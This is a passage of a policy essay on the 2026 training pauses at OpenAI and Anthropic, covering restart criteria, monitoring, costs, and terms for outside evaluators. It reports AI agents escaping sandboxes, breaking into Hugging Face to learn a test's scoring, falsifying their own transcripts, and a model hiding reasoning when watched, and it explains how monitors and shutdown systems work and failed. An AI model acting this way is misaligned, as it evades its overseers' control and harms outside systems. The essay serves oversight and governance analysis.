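The evidence for restarting came mainly from a red-teaming exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted research environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit"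 while hiding from its monitors.

That is useful evidence, because the exercise tested the defences directly and led to repairs. However, the assurance about what remained covers only easy, hidden routes, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not taken an easy one. Finding several new flaws also suggests there may be more. A stricter restart threshold would require another full round of attacks after the repairs, with no escapes in a set number of attempts.

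METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

The summer pause had still made OpenAI much better at noticing an escape. In July, the security alert that exposed the agents came more than two months after they had first left messages for one another. In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. However, OpenAI was not yet good enough at preventing or stopping an escape.

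### Anthropic's pause and its postponement

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its testing, and *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) attributed most of them to Mythos 5.

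Two weeks before the disclosure, Anthropic had told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Given the dates, it may already have stopped some training by then. Nolan listed several new controls, including a block on most outbound internet traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters, but no test that the company had to pass before resuming. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's summer pause fits his complaint, since the public learned of it only afterward.

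On 30 November, Amodei announced three further measures, none of them a response to an incident. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Finally, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research intended to make later models more capable.

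The postponement was meant to better protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the time. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It was training sensitive models on isolated clusters and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for part of the delay.

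Amodei promised to extend the postponement "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is a restart condition of a sort, but only Anthropic can tell whether the company has met it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a similar objection to Amodei's broader promise to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's essay did not explain why he expected the company to recognise that situation if it arose.

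Outsiders cannot easily check the postponement itself either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It accepts, however, that Anthropic moved something. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A pause could be designed to use the same kind of risk, even without inspectors, by having developers record their planned start dates in a document that they would face penalties for falsifying.

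The hold on releases will last until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. It did not affect Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which the company had released on 9 November. Anthropic had also held back its first Mythos model from February to June. This kind of hold, like OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October, does not slow work on the next model.

The 14-day wait restricts the use of a new model to help build its successor. Developers increasingly use their newest model this way, so it can speed up AI progress before any customer has tried it. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to help build the next one, though staff may use it for alignment, security and safety work. Researchers can still use the previous model for capabilities work. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, and he wants the law to require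 one of 60 to 90 days.

### Deciding what to stop and what to spare

A selective halt interrupts less work than a general one, but it works only if the developer knows which work is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and its staff's coding agents, which it considered the riskiest. The break-in came from evaluations that the monitoring did not cover. A selective halt based on the same judgment of risk would have left those evaluations running.

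OpenAI's later practice suggests a better sequence. It stopped a broad class of work before it understood what had happened, then released jobs individually as each met the new requirements. The developer then does not have to identify every dangerous job on the first day. An unfamiliar job stays stopped by default, and the team that wants to run it has to show that it is safe. The main burden is checking each job, which can take longer than the pause itself, so many of the Astra jobs were still waiting after the two-week stop had ended.

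Safety research needs separate treatment, because a pause that also stops the search for a solution could last indefinitely. However, a blanket exemption for safety research would have allowed the tests during which the Hugging Face incident happened. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills to decide what safeguards they needed, and it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to do so.

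OpenAI instead gave safety research priority. It explained in its August post on pacing that it was moving safety and alignment jobs into the new, more secure environments before others. These jobs had to meet the same security standard but had a shorter wait. This seems the better model for any pause that responds to an escape, since a researcher's good intentions don't make an agent less likely to escape. Even during the broader September halt, OpenAI needed to run some AI agents to test whether its repairs worked. A rule that stopped all AI activity would have prevented the company from gathering the evidence it needed to restart.

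Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work by its purpose. That makes more sense here than in a pause meant to contain an escaping model, because the wait is meant to slow the building of more capable models. The weakness, as Tech Trenches argues, is that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Some projects could count as either safety or capability work. A better method of spotting a model's mistakes, for example, might help researchers make it both more honest and more capable. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by listing the exempt projects before the wait begins and letting an embedded evaluator see how staff use the model.

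### The 30-minute rule

A pause that needs a meeting of senior managers will come too late to stop an agent that is already attacking something. OpenAI therefore made its on-call staff responsible for stopping individual activities. Its monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators that use more compute, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

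If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the default is to pause, nobody has to persuade a manager whose project would suffer.

The two periods add up to as much as an hour, and software can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident suggests that an hour would still have been fast enough in that case. The company found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it ultimately wants severe alerts to shut a run down without waiting for a person.

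The September escape tested these arrangements. According to TechSpot, a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes after it went out. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was the most serious kind of alert, the run lasted about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allowed. The most likely explanation is that the staff member assumed the automatic shutdown had worked, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

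A developer can guard against this by triggering the shutdown on harmless runs at unannounced times and recording how long each run takes to stop. The rule should also require the person on call to confirm that the activity has ended, since acknowledging an alert does not stop anything.

Anthropic's new system scans a model's actions as it works, automatically blocks anything that resembles an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task, and then alerts a person. This will sometimes end a harmless task, but one task is easy to restart. Automatic stopping would be a much worse way to decide whether to halt a large training run, where a false alarm could waste the time of hundreds of people. The case for it is therefore strongest for small pieces of work. Larger halts can wait for a person to look at the evidence, provided that the dangerous activity itself has already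 stopped.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between jobs. At that rate, a developer with 1,200 units of computing power for monitored work could use about 1,000 for the work and 200 for monitoring, so it would get roughly 17% less done than without monitoring. If only half of the developer's computing power goes to such work, the overall loss is about 8%.

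A two-week halt takes up about 4% of a year. Losing 17% of the monitored work for a whole year is equivalent to stopping that work for almost nine weeks, assuming that computing power is what limits it. The monitoring that followed OpenAI's summer pause may therefore have slowed work more over time than the pause itself did. A developer under commercial pressure might also be more tempted to cut back on monitoring quietly than to refuse a short pause, so anyone judging whether a mechanism is working should check how much of the work is still monitored several months later.

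Monitoring makes later pauses smaller because a developer that can see which run has gone wrong can stop only that run. Otherwise, it may have to stop everything, as OpenAI nearly did in September.

### What a delay buys

Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 depends on the claim that extra time is more useful than it was in 2023, because today's models show the problems that researchers need to study. In his September essay he argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also called Anthropic's six-week postponement very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

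The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much lower figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI development speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters enter a policy, such as a delay or a waiting period, and compare when the simulated developers reach a milestone with and without it. The milestones include an AI that could fully automate AI research at the level of the best human researchers, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Since nobody knows how quickly AI will speed up research, the forecasters consider a wide range of possibilities and report the median result.

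The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run while its research continued. Some simple arithmetic, much cruder than the group's simulation, shows why this matters. Suppose that the new model would make research faster by a fraction *s*, and that the company has to manage without it for *D* days. The company still makes progress during those days, only more slowly. The milestone then slips by:

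days lost = *D* × *s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

With a six-week delay, *D* is 42 days. If the new model would speed up research by 5%, the company loses two days. At 8% it loses about three, so the group's estimate roughly fits a next model that is a slightly better research assistant than the current one. If the next model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 21 days. If it halted all research for six weeks, it would lose the full 42.

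The arithmetic leaves out two important factors. Researchers will keep finding better training methods during the delay, and the postponed model will benefit from them, which reduces the time lost. On the other hand, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the postponement was only one of several costly measures, and that Anthropic was also moving staff out of capabilities work. If those people stay in their new jobs after January, the move could slow Anthropic by more than the postponement does.

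The same group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay, because the wait recurs with every new model and the delay happens only once. Each wait also has a larger effect if the improvement from one model to the next keeps growing. If developers kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI was speeding up its own development, it would postpone the automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

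Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explained that the delays are so short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result fits well with Lifland's but does not independently confirm it, because any error in the shared model would affect both. The estimates also assume that a wait applies throughout, while Anthropic has so far offered only an experiment at one company.

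Anthropic's postponement may be worthwhile even if the forecasters are exactly right. Their estimate of two to three days covers only how much later the danger arrives, not how much better prepared Anthropic will be when it starts training the next model. The company wanted to make that model's weights harder to steal, and it gains the full six weeks for that work. OpenAI's pauses show that security engineers can do something useful in less than two weeks. After its two-week stop, OpenAI could detect an escape within minutes, and during its 11-day halt it found and repaired flaws that it had not known about.

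A short pause is much less useful when nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe. After OpenAI's summer pause, testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez recounts that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Another fortnight of the same tests would probably not have settled the question, because the researchers needed better tests, and inventing those can take far longer than repairing a network.

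Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that careful work over a year or two could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years, because researchers do not yet know how to align superintelligent AI with any confidence. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In November, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause until alignment and security had improved greatly. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months. If the whole field stopped for six weeks, the pause would cover roughly an eighth to a quarter of that time, while a delay of two or three days would cover a negligible part of it.

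The two sides also disagree about the downsides of a delay. One fear is that a rival will catch up during a pause, which may leave the developer with less influence and no gain in safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is somewhat exaggerated. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slowing the leader would therefore slow its followers too, though not by as much. Holding back finished models could preserve the lead, since followers would have fewer models to learn from.

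By that argument, Anthropic's hold on releases is a better way to stay ahead than its postponement of training. But it is a worse way to gain time before AI becomes dangerous. A hold on releases does not by itself slow research inside the company, while a postponed run slows it slightly and a repeated wait somewhat more. To gain anything like Amodei's extra year, developers would have to restrict the research itself, which none of the pauses of 2026 did for longer than a few weeks.

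## Taking advice from outside bodies

On 26 August 2026, three outside researchers published a long account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. The researchers could not have told the company whether restarting was safe, because they and OpenAI had agreed at the start not to cover how well its safeguards worked or what repairs it planned. A developer that wants advice on a pause has to ask the question its decision depends on, and choose whom to ask, when, with what access, under what secrecy, and whether the answer will be binding.

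### Whom to ask, and when

Evaluators such as METR study what models can do and how they behave. A security firm is better at tracing an intruder through a network. A specialist nonprofit such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats, can judge whether a model would really help someone make a weapon. A government institute can run the same tests on several companies' models. Hassabis's imagined panel of great scientists would suit a broader question, such as whether anyone yet knows how to make a certain kind of model safe. It would be slow to assemble in an emergency, so a developer would need to appoint it in advance.

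After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI divided the review among outside organisations. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate its key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour and published their own report. OpenAI itself announced CrowdStrike's validation, so it is hard to tell what the firm checked or what doubts it had.

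Advice must also arrive in time. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, about nine and 12 weeks after the report came out. Reviews that take that long could not influence a two-week stop. Narrower work can be much faster. METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its agents, and the researchers wrote a first private report after two days on site.

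It may have helped that METR had just published a plan for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes a plan under which companies would log every incident in which agents clearly defied their users' or developers' intentions, and would submit the most serious to a deeper inquiry. A developer that accepts such a plan beforehand does not have to negotiate during a crisis.

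### Access and secrecy

Outside evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose describing each aspect of access separately. An evaluator may be able to question a model for weeks without learning how the company trained it, or read thousands of internal records without being able to run the model.

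Giving outside bodies wider access exposes more secrets. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few of its staff may see (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

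The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes two precautions under discussion in October. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator placed at one developer might have to stay away from the others during that placement. Observation would make it harder for staff to speak frankly, and keeping evaluators away from other developers would shrink the already small number of qualified people available. Anthropic and METR found a method with smaller drawbacks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

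### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR unpublished information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

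METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR published the report in May, seven weeks before OpenAI's agents began to organise the break-in. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but the agents showed the same willingness to act without permission. OpenAI widened its monitoring only after the break-in, so the warning does not seem to have prompted the change.

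The participating companies had no right to approve the public report, although they could remove or anonymise their own confidential information. METR promised to mention a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. A company could also leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and nobody outside would know.

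Because companies have the right to leave silently, a series of such reports could make the industry look safer than it was if those with bad results tended to leave. METR could easily fix this by naming the participants before the work starts.

METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

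### The Hugging Face investigation

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days there over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out seven questions that both sides had agreed on. OpenAI had added one of them, about whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct.

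The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Because they were chosen this way, they were useful for reconstructing an attack but a poor guide to how typical the attackers were. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from nearly every agent that had used the main message board. To check the new set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

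About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had joined the attack. The investigation also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored. The Decoder had earlier reported, from OpenAI's first statement, that they broke in to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so hiding the answers better would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

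The researchers also found that roughly 7% of the agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, replacing the recorded command with another. All the cases they found were small trials. A more capable model might falsify a developer's logs well enough to fool an outside reviewer who relies on them.

The researchers could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The three researchers also had only six days, so reading everything themselves would have meant more than 70 transcripts a day each, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

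OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. It let METR publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The report was posted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash, required by law if necessary.

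METR answered that OpenAI had been forthcoming, and that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. That concern is reasonable for a body that companies can refuse, but it does not apply to the transportation board, which can investigate without an invitation.

OpenAI used the findings in its own 37-page analysis (METR's was 91 pages), according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders therefore influenced how OpenAI understood the break-in, but they did not help set the conditions for restarting.

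### Tests by a government institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested how well leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI can carry out cyberattacks. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an essay comparing the results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied, including on the institute's broader challenges.

The institute's later tests had a more direct effect. During them, the two companies' models took unauthorised actions that contributed to Anthropic's summer pause. Of all the outside work in 2026, this came closest to making a developer pause, although the institute discovered the behaviour because a test went wrong, and Anthropic chose how to respond.

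Testing several developers also showed that the problem was not confined to one. METR, citing the institute's incident report, noted that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. A company investigating only its own models could easily have thought the problem was unique to them.

### Reviewing a developer's own case

A less intrusive method is to let the developer argue that its models are safe and have an outsider review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. For many claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted report, and this time also assessed Anthropic's redactions. This is a useful safeguard because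 readers cannot judge redactions without seeing the text that was removed.

When METR criticised the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it assessed separately whether each major claim gave enough information, was rigorously analysed and was supported by the evidence. METR issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version similarly, so the advice may have improved the document.

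Two three-week exercises had a more practical aim. In the first, METR sent a staff member to attack part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, with results published in March. METR later joined Redwood in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. A developer can fix a weakness much more easily than it can settle a dispute about how strong an argument is, though someone still has to check the fix.

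METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, published in November, had the deepest access and was the most heavily redacted. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz lists what the researchers saw, including scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

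Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is sound within limits, but it would justify hiding any finding that explained how a developer was making progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

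Even so, outsiders learned details that were highly relevant to judging whether Anthropic was slowing down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

A company can withhold a report from the public and still show it to an outside body. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An agreement could provide the same access without a subpoena by requiring the company to send an unredacted copy to a named official. The official could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion without rivals seeing that evidence.

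### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators permanently inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station in banks. The reasoning is that a large bank knows its risks better than any outsider can, so an examiner needs to be there to notice trouble before the public suffers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's update of 15 October, which makes it possible to compare what the company promised with what it delivered.

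| | Promised in September | In place by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A team from an outside body such as METR | Six METR staff; other bodies with less access |
| Access | Ongoing and similar to an employee's | Company hardware, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Task | Check safety practices and commitments, report incidents, assess training as well as finished models | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices |
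| Publication | Key findings free of editorial control | No veto over METR, but narrow redactions; SecureBio needs approval |

With METR, Anthropic kept most of its promise. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the November study, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded programme.

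Evaluators' access to the model architecture matters because Amodei had promised scrutiny of training, and a model's design can affect how it learns and how easily people can monitor it. Anthropic feared that evaluators who might also work for other companies could leak architectural details. It said it would generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it, which leaves Anthropic to decide when its evaluators need them.

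The arrangement with SecureBio is further from the promise. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Given the earlier lapse in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, this chapter is a poor place to keep a veto over publication. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

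Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with bodies other than METR were at an early stage.

In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. Six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up with them. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's move exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

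Krell's objection is strongest if readers take the team's silence about some part of Anthropic as evidence that the part is safe. The team can still be useful if it says which areas it examined. It could also focus on the few decisions that matter most to a pause, such as whether the company has met its own conditions for restarting.

A deeper flaw in the banking comparison is that Anthropic chose METR and can presumably choose someone else, while a bank does not choose its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. By late November, Amodei was proposing legislation to require embedded evaluators, which could remove this weakness if the law also specified who appoints them.

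### How independent are the evaluators?

METR does not charge developers for its assessments. Donors fund it, and in August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does accept free use of developers' models. That use was worth about $400,000 during the Hugging Face investigation.

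That is less than 0.6% of the money METR had just raised, so it could probably have paid. But it could not have bought everything OpenAI provided. OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that were blocking their analysis. METR depends on developers mainly for access, and covering its own costs would not change that. A commercial evaluator may depend on developers for both access and future business.

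Critics have also raised personal ties. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in funding for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of Dario Amodei. The connection is indirect and is weak evidence about METR's present work, which has included unfavourable verdicts on Anthropic. An evaluator should still declare such a tie, and in September OpenAI proposed that assessors disclose conflicts of interest.

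METR has sometimes played down its own role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access. METR had never had a duty to warn people of anything alarming, although some assumed it would.

The most open dispute was over the right to publish. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

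Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But a contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That clause can work much like a veto if a company may define what is confidential.

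More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. On 14 October, METR published its own proposed terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Outside bodies are also short of staff. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for all the assessments that companies and governments want from them. If a pause cannot end without advice from one small organisation, a backlog there could determine when development restarts, rather than the agreed criteria.

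### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may be unsure what they are allowed to share. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

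The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

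These accounts do not settle who was right. An employee with a duty to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something improperly, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule in a way that frightens others into silence. But the dispute shows the danger of leaving it unclear what employees may tell evaluators. METR's proposal for private interviews would help only if the developer also told its staff in writing what they could discuss and promised not to punish them for answering an evaluator's questions within those limits.

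### Advice or consent

None of these arrangements let an outsider keep work stopped. METR's rights at Anthropic are limited to examining, reaching conclusions and publishing. Anthropic's policy sometimes requires approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is the nearest equivalent to consent, but the Trust is part of the company's own governance.

The argument for requiring an outside body's consent is that a developer judging its own case has much to gain from a favourable answer. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to delay the work it defended in its February report until it had answered METR's criticism.

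However, a veto would put more pressure on the evaluator. METR admits that its need for good relations affected its judgement even when the worst it could do was publish something embarrassing. Developers would have a much stronger reason to seek out a lenient evaluator if the evaluator could halt a major training run. An evaluator would also share the blame if a restart it approved went wrong, which might make it too cautious, or reluctant to admit a mistake later. Requiring consent therefore works best when the developer can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator.

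As a middle option, a developer could give its adviser the power to delay. Suppose that 100 flagged models have each passed one retest and that nine are still dangerous, as in the earlier example. The adviser objects to half of the dangerous models and, wrongly, to a fifth of the 91 harmless ones. If each objection adds two weeks, the harmless models lose about 36 weeks in total, and the adviser catches four or five dangerous ones. That is about eight weeks of needless delay for each dangerous model caught, which is worth accepting if the danger is serious. This assumes that two weeks is enough to find the fault. If it isn't, the developer can resume work on a dangerous model after the delay, whereas a body with the power of consent could still refuse.

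### Minimum terms

An outside body can influence a developer's decision without having a veto, but only if the developer agrees to certain terms before it needs the advice.

1. The agreement names the decision. For a restart, the adviser must be able to ask whether the repairs work and whether the evidence meets the restart threshold, as well as what went wrong.

2. Work stays stopped until the advice arrives or a fixed deadline passes. The deadline should run from the day the adviser receives the necessary access, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying it.

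3. The adviser chooses what to examine. It can draw its own samples, interview staff privately and test the model concerned. A developer that has to lock away a dangerous model should keep a copy that the adviser can question in a sealed environment.

4. The developer may remove only categories of information that both sides have listed beforehand. The adviser can publish its conclusion, describe its access and say whether the redactions weaken the public case. A named official outside the company receives the unredacted version.

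5. Both sides declare payments, free services and personal ties. If either side ends the consultation early, the adviser may announce that it has ended.

6. Employees know in writing what they may tell the adviser, and the developer cannot punish them for staying within those rules.

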